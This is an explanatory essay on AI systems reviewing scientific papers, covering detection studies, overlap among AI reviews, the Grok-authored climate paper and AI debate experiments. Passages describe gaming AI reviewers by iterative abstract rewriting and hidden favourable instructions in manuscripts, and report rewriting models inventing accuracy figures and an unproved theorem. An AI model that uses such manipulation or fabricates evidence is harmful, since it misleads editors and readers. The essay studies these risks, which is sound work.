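Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms and find how many of the human criticisms the AI reviewers had also made. They first tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled, and they corrected the results for its error rate. A single AI reviewer matched about 27 per cent of a human reviewer's criticisms, roughly as many as a second human reviewer did. The three AI reviewers together matched 46 per cent of the human criticisms and 59 per cent of the fully positive ones.

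A journal that replaced its human reviewers with these three systems would therefore have lost about four in ten of the best human criticisms. It would also have gained criticisms that the human reviewers had not made. These were about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82 per cent of them were correct, though the scientists rated them highly significant somewhat less often than the other AI criticisms.

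For 83 per cent of the human criticisms, at least one AI reviewer had criticised the same part of the paper, but often for a different reason. An AI review of the rainfall paper might criticise the section on rain gauges for giving no margin of error, but not mention the snow. An editor who read this could easily conclude that someone had checked the gauges properly.

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark from the same ratings, with an AI judge in place of the scientists. Later models still fell short on it. Claude Opus 4.7 matched 39 per cent of the best human criticisms and Opus 4.5 matched 38 per cent. The limit of five criticisms explains part of the shortfall, since GPT-5.4 rose from 27 to 42 per cent when it could make fifteen. Companies have since released stronger models, so these figures may understate what an AI reviewer can find.

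### Tests with planted errors

Planting errors in a manuscript gives researchers a list of right answers to check reviews against, which preference ratings lack. In a 2008 experiment, 607 reviewers assessed papers on clinical trials without knowing that researchers had inserted methodological errors, such as faulty random assignment of patients to treatments. They found about 27 per cent of the errors. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint extending this test to 15 language models. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 per cent, and even the weakest found more than half.

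The 2008 manuscripts might have been in the models' training data, so Rust's team added 58 clinical trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. The best result there was 99 per cent. Two other AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed answer key with the reviewers' identities hidden, according to Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*. Anthropic made both of these models and the top-scoring reviewer, so it would be worth having people mark a sample, though a fixed answer key leaves much less room for favouritism than asking which review is better.

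The comparison with human reviewers is less reliable. Nobody had asked the 607 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one bad enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model keeps checking after it finds such an error. GeekWeek adds that the models can draw on current guidelines for clinical trials, not all of which were available to the reviewers in 2008.

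Even so, the best models' scores are high, and Ma's warning that automated checkers find too few significant errors to act as a filter may no longer hold for errors of this kind. But clinical trials follow detailed common standards, and methodologists already know to look for the 14 error types. Other papers can fail in ways that no checklist mentions, and a test that uses planted errors can include only those that somebody has thought of. For example, noticing that rain gauges miss snow in a windy basin requires knowledge of the place as well as of method.

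A high detection rate also does not measure how often a reviewer raises false alarms, because a reviewer who objected to every sentence would find every planted error. Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found that different AI products judged identical excerpts differently. They recommend that a person evaluate an AI's concern before accepting that there is a flaw.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 100 have a fatal flaw, and an AI reviewer correctly flags 96 of these. If it also flags 20 per cent of the 900 sound papers, that adds 180 false alarms, and only 35 per cent of the 276 flagged papers have a fatal flaw. The false alarm rate here is invented, but even a fairly low rate can produce more false alarms than true reports when most papers are sound. Someone would have to check the 276 flagged papers, but that would take far less work than reviewing all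 1,000, so the AI reviewer could still be worth having.

### Detecting a false result

A reviewer can find an error in a paper without showing that its result is false. A trial with faulty random assignment may still have reached the right conclusion, and a paper with no visible mistake can report an effect that does not exist. To test whether reviewers detect false results, researchers would need papers whose findings later work has confirmed or refuted, and reviewers who did not know the outcome. For an AI reviewer, the outcome would also have to be absent from its training data. None of these studies ran such a test. The 82 papers that Kim and colleagues used had all passed peer review, and the scientists judged the criticisms without trying to establish whether each paper's conclusions were true.

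There is no reason to think human reviewers are good at finding the errors that matter either. Journals published both Andrew Wakefield's vaccine paper and a satellite temperature record that showed false cooling. Other researchers later corrected them by collecting more data or re-examining the old data, which a reviewer, human or AI, often cannot do with only a manuscript.

These comparisons provide little evidence about climate science in particular, because none of them focuses on climate or other geoscience papers. Kim and colleagues' sample includes at least one paper based on climate model output, the air-pollution study, but a single mistaken criticism of that paper does not show how well AI reviewers would do across the field.

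An AI reviewer probably has a better chance of catching an error in a climate paper if somebody has already written about that kind of error. For instance, a language model that had learned from the published warning about averaging all the CMIP6 models could apply it to the rainfall paper. Before 1998, a reviewer could not have learned from any published paper that the satellites' loss of height was producing a false cooling. Somebody had to work that out from the physics of the orbit. The wind-blown snow is an intermediate case. Hydrologists have published measurements of how much snow gauges miss, so an AI reviewer could raise that problem. It could not tell whether the gauges in this basin had shields unless the paper included that detail, but it could ask the authors.

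## Whether criticism stays varied and hard to game

The tests by Kim and colleagues and by Ruslan Rust's team mostly scored AI reviewers one at a time. But a journal relies on several reviewers, and a panel of good reviewers can do badly if they all miss the same faults.

### Why a panel can be worse than its members

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the rainfall paper has one fatal flaw and each of three human reviewers has a 40 per cent chance of noticing it. If their chances are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so the panel catches it about 78 per cent of the time.

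Now suppose an AI reviewer catches such flaws 60 per cent of the time, and the journal runs three copies of it. If the copies share every blind spot, the second and third add nothing, and the panel still catches only 60 per cent. Three independent humans would catch 78 per cent, even though each of them is worse than the AI reviewer. A panel of two humans and one AI reviewer, all independent of one another, would catch the most, at 86 per cent, because all three would miss a flaw only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 of the time.

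Real reviewers partly overlap in what they catch, and the comparison between AI and human reviewers depends on how much each kind does so. Suppose three AI reviewers behave as a single reviewer on a share *c* of papers and independently on the rest. They then catch the flaw with probability 0.6*c* + 0.936(1 − *c*), which drops below the humans' 78 per cent once *c* exceeds about 0.45. Similarly, if three human reviewers had the same training and behaved as a single reviewer on more than about 48 per cent of papers, one AI reviewer would catch the flaw more often than they would.

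Overlap can also mislead an editor, who may take the same objection in three reports as confirmation, or the lack of objections in all three as a sign that the paper is sound. As Goldman pointed out, agreement is evidence for a claim only if the sources would have been less likely to agree on it had it been false.

### How alike AI reviews are

Baumann and colleagues looked for such overlap in the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026. Pangram, a company that makes detection software, had labelled 21 per cent of the reviews as fully AI-generated, and Baumann and colleagues compared these with the rest. The rest included the roughly one third of all reviews that showed lighter AI editing, and this may have made the two groups look more alike than they were.

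In 58 of almost 160,000 comments searched to check the labels, authors accused a particular review of being AI-written. The software had classed 50 of those 58 reviews as fully AI-generated. This is somewhat reassuring, but authors probably notice the crudest cases, so the check is little guide to how the software handles carefully edited reviews. It also cannot show how often the software wrongly flags human-written reviews, although an earlier evaluation found almost no false alarms among ICLR reviews from 2022.

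The comparison used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, AI reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, and the other reviews had 0.467. The gap is 0.29 standard deviations, which means that if both sets of similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. AI reviews were also longer, and among reviews of similar length the gap shrank to 0.14 standard deviations, which lowers the 58 to about 54.

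This effect is small and concerns reviews of different papers. It shows that AI reviews are somewhat similar in style, but not that two reviewers of the same paper overlooked the same flaw.

Baumann and colleagues found a much larger gap when they had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the ICLR papers. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations. However, both models worked from a single prompt that fixed the format of the review. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22 per cent of the papers, whereas no phrase of similar length appeared in even 1 per cent of a sample of the AI reviews that ICLR actually received. Real reviewers write their own prompts, so the experiment probably exaggerates how alike AI reviews are in practice.

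The scores from the experiment also moved together:

| Pairs of reviewers | Correlation of scores | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude | 0.49 | 60 |
| Two humans, same 60 papers | 0.14 | 359 |
| Two humans, all ICLR 2026 papers | 0.18 | 112,180 |
| One AI and one human | 0.15 | 476 |

An AI reviewer agreed with a human about as well as another human did, but the two AI reviewers agreed with each other much more. With only 60 pairs, the true correlation between the AI reviewers could plausibly lie between about 0.27 and 0.66, but even the lower figure is above the human correlations.

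Agreement among AI reviews could mean that they are accurate. Baumann and colleagues argue against this because AI scores predicted ICLR's decisions less well than human scores did. Among papers with both kinds of review, an accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one 82 per cent of the time using human scores, and 71 per cent using scores from AI-generated reviews. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who made the decisions had read these scores, and acceptance doesn't show that a paper is right. Most papers also had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average less noisy. Among papers with at least two of each, the figures were 80 and 75 per cent.

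### Whether reviewers raise the same problems

Embeddings mix wording with content, so they cannot show whether two reviewers found the same fault. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured this more directly. A language model listed the separate problems in each review, then grouped entries that described the same problem in the same part of the paper. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer raises eight problems, another raises six, and they share one, the overlap is one sixth, or 17 per cent.

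At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0 per cent in 2026 to 21.3 per cent in 2027. Reviewers still raised about seven problems each, but a third reviewer added only 5.46 that the other two had not raised, down from 6.12. Three reviews together contained 19.0 distinct problems instead of 19.9, so authors lost about 5 per cent of the distinct criticisms they would otherwise have received, even though overlap nearly doubled.

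AI use seems to account for part of this. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that detection software flagged as AI text overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Gusev found a gap of 5.4 points across five journal sources. Flagged reviews also overlapped more at one of those sources, Copernicus, which publishes geoscience journals. That result is the closest this evidence comes to climate science.

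When a model rewrote old human reviews without changing their points, the measured overlap between them rose by less than one percentage point, so a shared style seems to add little to the overlap between AI reviews. Overlap among reviews not flagged as AI-written also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 per cent. Some of their writers may have put a chatbot's ideas in their own words, or something else about reviewing may have changed.

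None of this proves that AI use caused the overlap. Reviewers who delegate may be busier than others, and busy reviewers may stick to obvious complaints with or without a chatbot. The study also relied on language models for its measurements. Human labels provided a check on how well the model listed the problems, but only other language models checked how it grouped them. Three of these gave results in the same direction, though a study of whether models share errors can't rely too heavily on their agreement. AI systems also wrote all of the paper's text and code, for which Gusev takes responsibility.

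Reviewers' use of language models may so far have had little effect on decisions. Gusev cites a randomised trial at ICML 2026 in which allowing limited use made reviews 5.5 to 7 per cent longer but barely changed scores or decisions.

### Writing to please the reviewer

If many journals use similar AI reviewers, authors have a reason to learn what those reviewers score highly. Baumann and colleagues tested how easy this would be by giving a language model the full source text of a paper and an AI review of it, and asking for a version that would score higher. AI reviewers then scored the new version. The procedure, which they call "paper laundering", involved no new experiments and cost about 25 cents per paper.

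Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of prompts and models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 4 means just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 means just above it, so the average gain is less than a quarter of the gap between them. It would change the outcome only for papers already near the threshold, though a selective conference has many of those.

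Most of the changes were in wording. On average, the rewriting added about 52 hedging words per paper, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed about 29. It also added about 34 words of emphasis, such as "robust", and removed 23. But when Baumann and colleagues read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, they found that one had gained a section of made-up accuracy figures and another a theorem with no proof. Some of the rise in scores may therefore have come from what looked like new evidence, which could have fooled a human reviewer too. They did not ask people to score the rewritten papers, so their experiment cannot show that AI reviewers are easier to fool than humans.

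That objection appears in a review by GPT-5.1. Baumann and colleagues printed two AI reviews of their own manuscript, with scores of 8 and 7.5 out of 10. Both reviews criticised the use of few models and a single prompt, the small sample of 60 papers, and the use of embeddings to measure how varied arguments are. Baumann and colleagues had already admitted all three weaknesses in the manuscript. Only the GPT-5.1 review included a request for people to judge the rewritten papers, a useful criticism that was not on the manuscript's own list. This is a single case, but it shows both the overlap that Baumann and colleagues complain of and some of the value that they play down.

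Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed much less of each paper. They rewrote only the abstract, about 3.5 per cent of the text in their conference papers, and left everything else alone. Their program worked by trial and error:

1. A language model writes four new versions of the abstract.
2. An AI reviewer scores the whole paper several times with each version.
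3. The program keeps the version with the highest average score, if it beats the current one, and repeats the process up to five times.

One strategy kept the abstract's exact meaning, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and another exaggerated the paper's claims. The main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI systems. An attempt counted as a success if the average score from eight new reviews rose by more than chance would easily explain.

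Taking the best of the three strategies, about 38 per cent of attempts succeeded. Among the successes, scores rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. If scores had stayed the same in the failed attempts, the average gain over all papers would have been about 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively, close to what Baumann and colleagues found. Trying three strategies also gives each paper three chances to succeed by luck, so up to about 15 per cent of papers could have passed the test without any real effect, well below the observed rate.

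Results for journal papers were weaker. On 20 medical papers from *Nature Communications*, the best single strategy succeeded four times with Gemini and once with GPT, and one success is what chance alone would produce. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the abstract makes up a smaller part of these longer papers.

Most worryingly, the reviewers' marks for soundness, meaning whether the methods and evidence support the claims, rose by more than their marks for presentation, although the methods and evidence were the same. The rainfall group could in principle get a better mark for its gauges by describing them differently. Li and colleagues also warn that inflated reviews could sway human editors, but they did not test this. Most of their tests used small, cheap models, and stronger ones may be harder to influence.

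Some authors have tried the cruder method of hiding text in their manuscripts that instructs AI reviewers to be favourable. Most conferences forbid this and reject papers in which they find it. A rewritten abstract, however, breaks no rule, and an editor could hardly tell it from ordinary polishing.

### Monocultures and illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett compare science that depends on a few AI tools to a farm that grows a single crop. The farm produces more in good years, but one pest can destroy the whole crop.

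"Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" describes two kinds of monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools and neglect others. In a monoculture of knowers, they treat AI as a neutral substitute for people with different backgrounds, although any tool reflects the outlook of its makers and its training data. The paper gives AI that judges papers as one example of a tool that appeals to scientists because it appears objective.

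The narrowing does harm because scientists don't notice it. According to Messeri and Crockett, scientists may think they understand a subject better than they do, that they have explored every hypothesis when they have explored only those the tools can handle, or that the tools' output reflects no particular point of view. Scientists could then produce more research while understanding less. This resembles Longino's worry about assumptions that a whole community shares.

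Later studies have tested parts of this argument. The rise in overlap that Gusev found comes closest to measuring narrowing among reviewers. Baumann and colleagues found that the abstracts and introductions of their rewritten papers were more alike than those of the originals, by about one standard deviation, though models from one company had done all the rewriting. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) argues that AI review will favour standard work and that authors will write to suit it. Its experiment tests a detector of AI-written reviews, so it gives no evidence for either prediction.

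None of these studies tests the illusions directly. A researcher could do so by asking editors how thoroughly they think a set of reviews has examined a paper, then comparing their answers with the faults the reviews missed. Until then, the claim that scientists will mistake narrow criticism for thorough criticism is a plausible conjecture, supported by more general research on how people overestimate what they understand.

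### When models learn from their own reviews

The worry about monocultures grows if the same family of models writes papers, reviews them, and is then trained on both. Ma mentions a possible feedback loop in which AI reviewers assess AI-written submissions. The reviewers would favour papers written in a style like their own. The approved papers and their reviews would then enter the next model's training data, which would strengthen that preference.

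Parts of this loop already exist. AI systems write papers, and about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 reviews were probably AI-generated. At Agents4Science, an experimental 2025 conference, AI systems were both authors and reviewers, although human experts looked at the higher-scoring papers. ICLR publishes its reviews, so developers can train models on them, but AI companies rarely disclose exactly what data they train on.

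There is also weak evidence that AI reviewers favour papers rewritten by related models. When GPT models rewrote papers in a study by Baumann and colleagues, GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores by more than Claude did. No Claude model rewrote papers, so the experiment can't show whether GPT reviewers favour rewrites by related models or raise their scores more for rewrites in general.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, tested the training step under controlled conditions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, and had it review papers from 2024. They then trained further copies on mixtures of the official 2024 reviews and the model's own, with the model's reviews making up none, a third, two thirds or all of each mixture. Each copy reviewed the same 2,000 papers, none of which had been used in training.

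The copy trained only on AI reviews gave a narrower range of verdicts than the copy trained only on official ones. It gave a 3, a clear rejection, in 11 per cent of reviews, compared with 20 per cent for the other copy, and a 6, just above the threshold, in 40 per cent, compared with 33. Its separate reviews of the same paper differed by about 11 per cent less, and its reviews of different papers varied by about 5 per cent less. The lower share of clear rejections is a problem for anyone who relies on reviewers to stop weak papers.

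A second round of training on AI reviews made the models' reviews even less varied. But when the second round used only official reviews, a model previously trained partly on AI reviews produced reviews about as varied as those of a model that had not been. The loss of variety was therefore reversible as long as new reviews from outside the training loop were available. Chatbots may have written some of the official reviews, which would make outside reviews harder to obtain as more reviewers delegate the writing.

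This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but it does not show that the mechanism is already changing the large commercial models. Those models learn from far more varied material, and their developers adjust them in many other ways. Nobody has observed the whole loop, in which papers, reviews and later models all make one another more uniform.

### Whether human reviewers are any better

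Defenders of AI review can reply that human reviewers also follow fashions. Barbara McClintock's colleagues shared assumptions that made her claim that genetic elements can move look implausible, and more reviewers from the same circle would not have helped her. Some researchers have also gamed human review by forming collusion rings, whose members arrange to review one another's papers favourably.

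Baumann and colleagues answer that people with different expertise make different errors, which partly cancel out, while similar models all err in the same direction. This is true of individual quirks but not of an assumption that a whole field shares, because nothing cancels it. But an AI reviewer trained on the field's papers would probably have absorbed the same assumption, so replacing the humans would not remove it.

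In the available figures, human criticism is more varied than AI criticism. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for two humans. People who objected at random would also rarely overlap, but the specialists in that study judged most of the human criticisms correct, so the variety was not just noise.

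It is harder to say whether AI or human reviewers are easier to game, because nobody has run Li and colleagues' procedure on humans, who may also give better marks to a well-framed abstract. The main difference is that an author can test many drafts on an AI reviewer before submitting. Li and colleagues' program collected well over a hundred reviews in five minutes for about a dollar and kept the changes that raised the score, while no author could send a hundred versions of a manuscript to the same hydrologist. King and Worthington's proposal that editors use private prompts would make such testing less useful, but not useless, because abstracts tuned to one model and prompt often raised scores with others too, though less reliably.

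Another reply is that journals could restore variety by using different models, prompts or roles. *ReviewerToo* (2025) suggests giving each AI reviewer different priorities, such as theory or experiments. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents search the literature and question the paper before writing a review. The system scored 0.31 on a measure of how varied its reviews were, compared with up to 0.25 for other AI systems, almost zero for models trained specially on reviews, and 0.43 for human committees. So design matters a great deal, but the system's developers ran this test themselves, and it measures how much reviews differ, not how many faults they find.

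In Kim and colleagues' results, one AI reviewer matched about 27 per cent of a human's criticisms, and three different models together matched 46 per cent. If the three had missed criticisms independently, they would have matched about 61 per cent (1 − 0.73³), so the second and third models added a little over half of what independent reviewers would have added. Part of the shortfall is probably due to criticisms that are hard for any reviewer to think of, but adding models helps less when they miss the same criticisms, whatever the reason.

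Changing a model after training has been less promising so far. Ho and colleagues tried to restore variety by adjusting their narrowed model's internal activity, using a small set of official reviews as a guide. The model's reviews of different papers became slightly more varied, but its repeated reviews of the same paper became even more alike.

The evidence best supports the mixed panel in the opening example. According to Kim and colleagues, replacing one human reviewer with one AI reviewer leaves a panel's criticisms almost as varied as before. That holds only if the human reviewers still form their own opinions. If they read the AI's report first, or ask a chatbot for ideas, the three reviewers may repeat more of the same criticisms, making the panel closer to a single reviewer. Gusev's figures for unflagged reviews suggest that this may already be happening. An experiment at NeurIPS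 2026 should help measure the risk by randomly assigning reviewers to work alone, with a chatbot they can use as they like, or with more structured AI help. The area chairs who judge the reviews do not know which group each review came from.

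## What happens when an AI system argues in public about climate

Editors and area chairs weigh reviewers' arguments against one another, but most people who come across an argument about climate have nobody to do this for them. In March 2025 a paper with a chatbot as its lead author reached many such people, and one blog post promoting it had more than a million views.

### The paper and its review

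*A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Grok 3 beta, Cohler and colleagues, 2025) denies that human emissions of carbon dioxide are the main cause of global warming. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The human co-authors were Jonathan Cohler of Cohler & Associates, a company in Massachusetts; David Legates, a retired professor from the University of Delaware; Willie Soon, an astrophysicist who gave a Hungarian institute as his affiliation; and Franklin Soon of Marblehead High School.

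According to a note at the end of the paper, Grok wrote the entire manuscript. The co-authors pointed out what they considered oversights, such as missing papers by Willie Soon and the physicist Hermann Harde, and Grok then revised its assessment. They also had to correct many inaccurate references. The note calls the result Grok's "true belief at this point in time" but doesn't include the prompts, so nobody else can find out what Grok would have written without the co-authors' guidance.

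The paper appeared in *Science of Climate Change*, a journal that publishes work contradicting the IPCC. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* reports that the journal's publisher is the Norwegian Climate Realists, an organisation that opposes mainstream climate science, and that the journal is missing from several databases of scientific literature. The journal received the paper on 6 March, accepted it 12 days later and published it on 21 March.

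The journal says that at least two reviewers examine each paper. This paper's reviewers are anonymous, and its acknowledgements thank only "a reviewer and the editor-in-chief" for their edits. The editor-in-chief was Harde, according to *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial*, a report by the news agency AFP in the Bangkok Post. Harde wrote or co-wrote nine of the paper's 47 references, so he had an interest in its conclusions.

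Twelve days is very fast, but it doesn't prove that nobody read the paper. One reference has an access date of 13 March, a week after submission, so somebody was still working on the text. The remaining mistakes are better evidence about the quality of the review.

### What the paper claims, and the objections

The paper makes five main claims:

- Human emissions are only about 4 per cent of the carbon that enters the air each year, and carbon dioxide stays there for about four years, so human emissions cannot have built up.
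- Temperature changes come before changes in carbon dioxide, by 6 to 12 months in modern records and about 800 years in ice cores. This suggests that warming raises carbon dioxide more than the reverse.
- Climate models warm too fast and match the observed ups and downs of temperature poorly.
- The IPCC relies on one reconstruction of the sun's past output, although 27 exist, and some of the others could explain half or all of the warming.
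- Adjustments to weather-station records exaggerate the warming.

Some of this criticism has support among mainstream scientists. The IPCC accepts that models have overestimated warming high above the tropics, and many climate scientists agree with the paper that the highest emissions scenario is implausible.

The paper's own figures contradict its argument about carbon. The paper gives human emissions as 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, with the oceans taking up about 5 billion and the land about 3 billion. That would leave 2 billion tonnes in the air each year, while measurements show closer to 5 billion. Both amounts are less than human emissions, so nature is absorbing more carbon than it releases and cannot be the source of the increase.

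Four years is about right for a single molecule, and the glossary of the IPCC's 2007 report gives the same figure. But most molecules that leave the air are replaced by others from the sea or from plants, so their leaving doesn't change the total. Coins may pass through a shop's till within hours, but the money in the till still grows if the shop takes in a little more than it pays out each day.

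The paper also argues that emissions fell by 7 per cent during the 2020 lockdowns without any visible effect on carbon dioxide in the air. That fall was about 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon, which would have lowered the concentration by only about 0.3 parts per million. The yearly increase often varies by more than this for natural reasons, so nobody should have expected to see the effect.

Carbon dioxide can be both an effect and a cause of warming, so the fact that it sometimes rises after temperature does doesn't show that it isn't a cause. Carbon dioxide rises faster after an El Niño, partly because heat and drought reduce how much tropical plants absorb. This explains fluctuations around the long-term rise but not the rise itself. At the end of an ice age, changes in the Earth's orbit start the warming, the warmer ocean releases carbon dioxide, and this causes further warming.

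The paper judges the models partly by how well single runs correlate with observed monthly temperatures. El Niños in these runs don't occur on the same dates as real ones, so even a perfect model would score badly. For other comparisons, the paper uses weather stations in the contiguous United States, which covers less than 2 per cent of the Earth's surface.

The upper stratosphere has cooled, as physicists expect when carbon dioxide increases. If a brighter sun had caused the warming at the surface, the upper stratosphere should have warmed too. Adjustments to the temperature records increase the warming trend in the United States but slightly reduce it globally, because the largest corrections raise early ocean temperatures.

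A reviewer could have caught some of the errors with simple arithmetic. The abstract says the IPCC attributes about 1 watt per square metre of extra heating to human carbon dioxide. The paper later gives 3.7 watts for each doubling of the concentration and a rise so far of about 50 per cent. Because the effect grows with the logarithm of the concentration, these figures imply 3.7 × log₂(1.5), or about 2.2 watts, which is also the IPCC's estimate. The paper also puts total human emissions since 1750 at 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon, but the true figure is roughly 700 billion. This error probably comes from confusing carbon with carbon dioxide, which weighs 3.7 times as much.

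Most of these arguments are old. Science Feedback examined similar claims about the sun and temperature measurements in its review of *Climate: The Movie*, a film in which Soon appears. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, told AFP that using AI was a way to make an old, false argument look new.

### What Grok's authorship can show

People who promoted the paper presented it as neutral and strictly logical. The best argument for this view is that a chatbot has no grant or career to protect and has learned from far more text than a person could read. In Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*, a press release that Grok also drafted, the human authors call Grok the paper's "intellectual backbone" and say that it carried out extensive data analysis.

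Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates scientific misconduct, objected that the paper contains no prompts. The authors call this a double standard because nobody asks human scientists to reveal their thought processes. Their reply resembles Peters's argument that human minds are opaque too. But a prompt is an instruction written by a person, not a machine's thought process, and publishing it would be like publishing a climate model's settings. The prompts matter even more here because the authors offer Grok's "true belief" as a reason to take the conclusion seriously.

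The note about authorship also weakens the claim of neutrality, because the human authors who guided the chatbot had an interest in the result, even if the chatbot had none. They chose which omissions to point out, and their examples are papers by one of them and by the journal's editor.

Grok's later answers seemed to contradict the paper. Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a "scam"?* reports that when users asked Grok about the paper, it cast doubt on both the work and the journal and said its name had been "used without my involvement". Black Dot Research says this was the same version of Grok, while the paper's authors say that AFP quoted an outdated one.

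Grok's disavowal of the paper is no better as evidence about the climate than its authorship, so it makes little difference who is right. A language model generates text that fits its training and the conversation so far. A chatbot answering one user normally has no record of its conversations with another, so Grok could not have remembered whether it wrote the paper. Someone interviewed for Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* said that a user can tell such a program which viewpoint to give. If Grok would argue for the IPCC as readily as against it, only the evidence it cites can support either position.

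### Borrowed credibility

Readers saw a paper that was peer-reviewed, came from a machine with no career to protect, and seemed to rest on computation. The journal carried out some kind of review, but nobody outside it can judge that review. It is also hard to verify how much the results rest on computation. The methods section lists several kinds of calculation, but the main correlations in the results are cited to earlier papers, and the paper includes no code. Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher, told AFP that anyone could claim to be unbiased by saying that an AI wrote the text.

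Longino's conditions were not fully met. She would welcome a venue for dissenters, but a journal founded to contradict one position gives that position's supporters little standing to criticise what it prints. No response to criticism was visible before publication, whereas the IPCC's authors must answer every comment in writing. Shared standards were not followed either, since the authors refused to disclose the prompts and most journals would have rejected an AI author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, says that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work.

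The public argument that followed was not much better. The authors demanded that AFP retract its report and apologise, but also challenged their critics to a debate. Some critics talked about Soon's funding from fossil fuel companies, which is a reason to check his claims carefully but doesn't make them false. Readers who wanted to know why the four-year figure was misleading would have learned little from either side.

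### Two AI systems before a human judge

The Grok paper gives only one side of the argument. Researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems have tested an alternative called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Its supporters hope false claims will be harder to defend than to expose.

In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they could not read, while two language models that had the text argued for different answers. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. However, the experiment had two advantages that public arguments about science rarely have: each story contained the answer, and a program checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine.

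Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used a harder case. They selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had labelled true or false using journal articles, such as whether surgical masks block aerosols better than homemade cloth ones. The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each session had four steps:

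1. The judge marks a claim as true or false and says how confident they are.
2. One or two copies of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, argue about it. In a debate, the copies take opposite sides. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argues for a side assigned at random.
3. This continues for three rounds, in which the judge can question the AI systems but cannot read their sources.
4. The judge answers again.

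There were 448 sessions of each kind. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while the single adviser left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Judges with mainstream views benefited most, finishing with 71.1 per cent accuracy after debate and 55.9 per cent after a single adviser. Sceptics finished at 69.0 and 64.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

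The average for the single adviser hides large effects in both directions:

| Judge's first answer | Side the adviser argued for | Judge right at the end | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 89.6% | 135 |
| Right | False | 49.3% | 140 |
| Wrong | True | 74.7% | 83 |
| Wrong | False | 18.9% | 90 |

Here "true" means the factually correct side. When the adviser argued for the wrong side, about half the judges who had started with the right answer abandoned it. With the rows combined, judges were right about 84 per cent of the time after hearing an adviser who argued for the correct side, and 37 per cent after hearing one who argued for the wrong side.

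On these figures, a single adviser would sometimes be better than a debate. If judges responded in the same way to an adviser that was right with probability *q*, their accuracy would be about 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*), which exceeds debate's 70 per cent when *q* is above about 0.7. For questions that an AI system usually gets right, adding an opponent to argue for the wrong answer could therefore make judges less accurate. Debate is most useful when the judge cannot tell how reliable the adviser is.

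Debate's advantage may be smaller than it looks. The judges did the single-adviser sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Those 51 had also had practice. They started the debates with only slightly higher accuracy, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

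The judges were also overconfident in both conditions. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than that, and 0.335 after hearing from a single adviser, which is worse than always saying 50 per cent.

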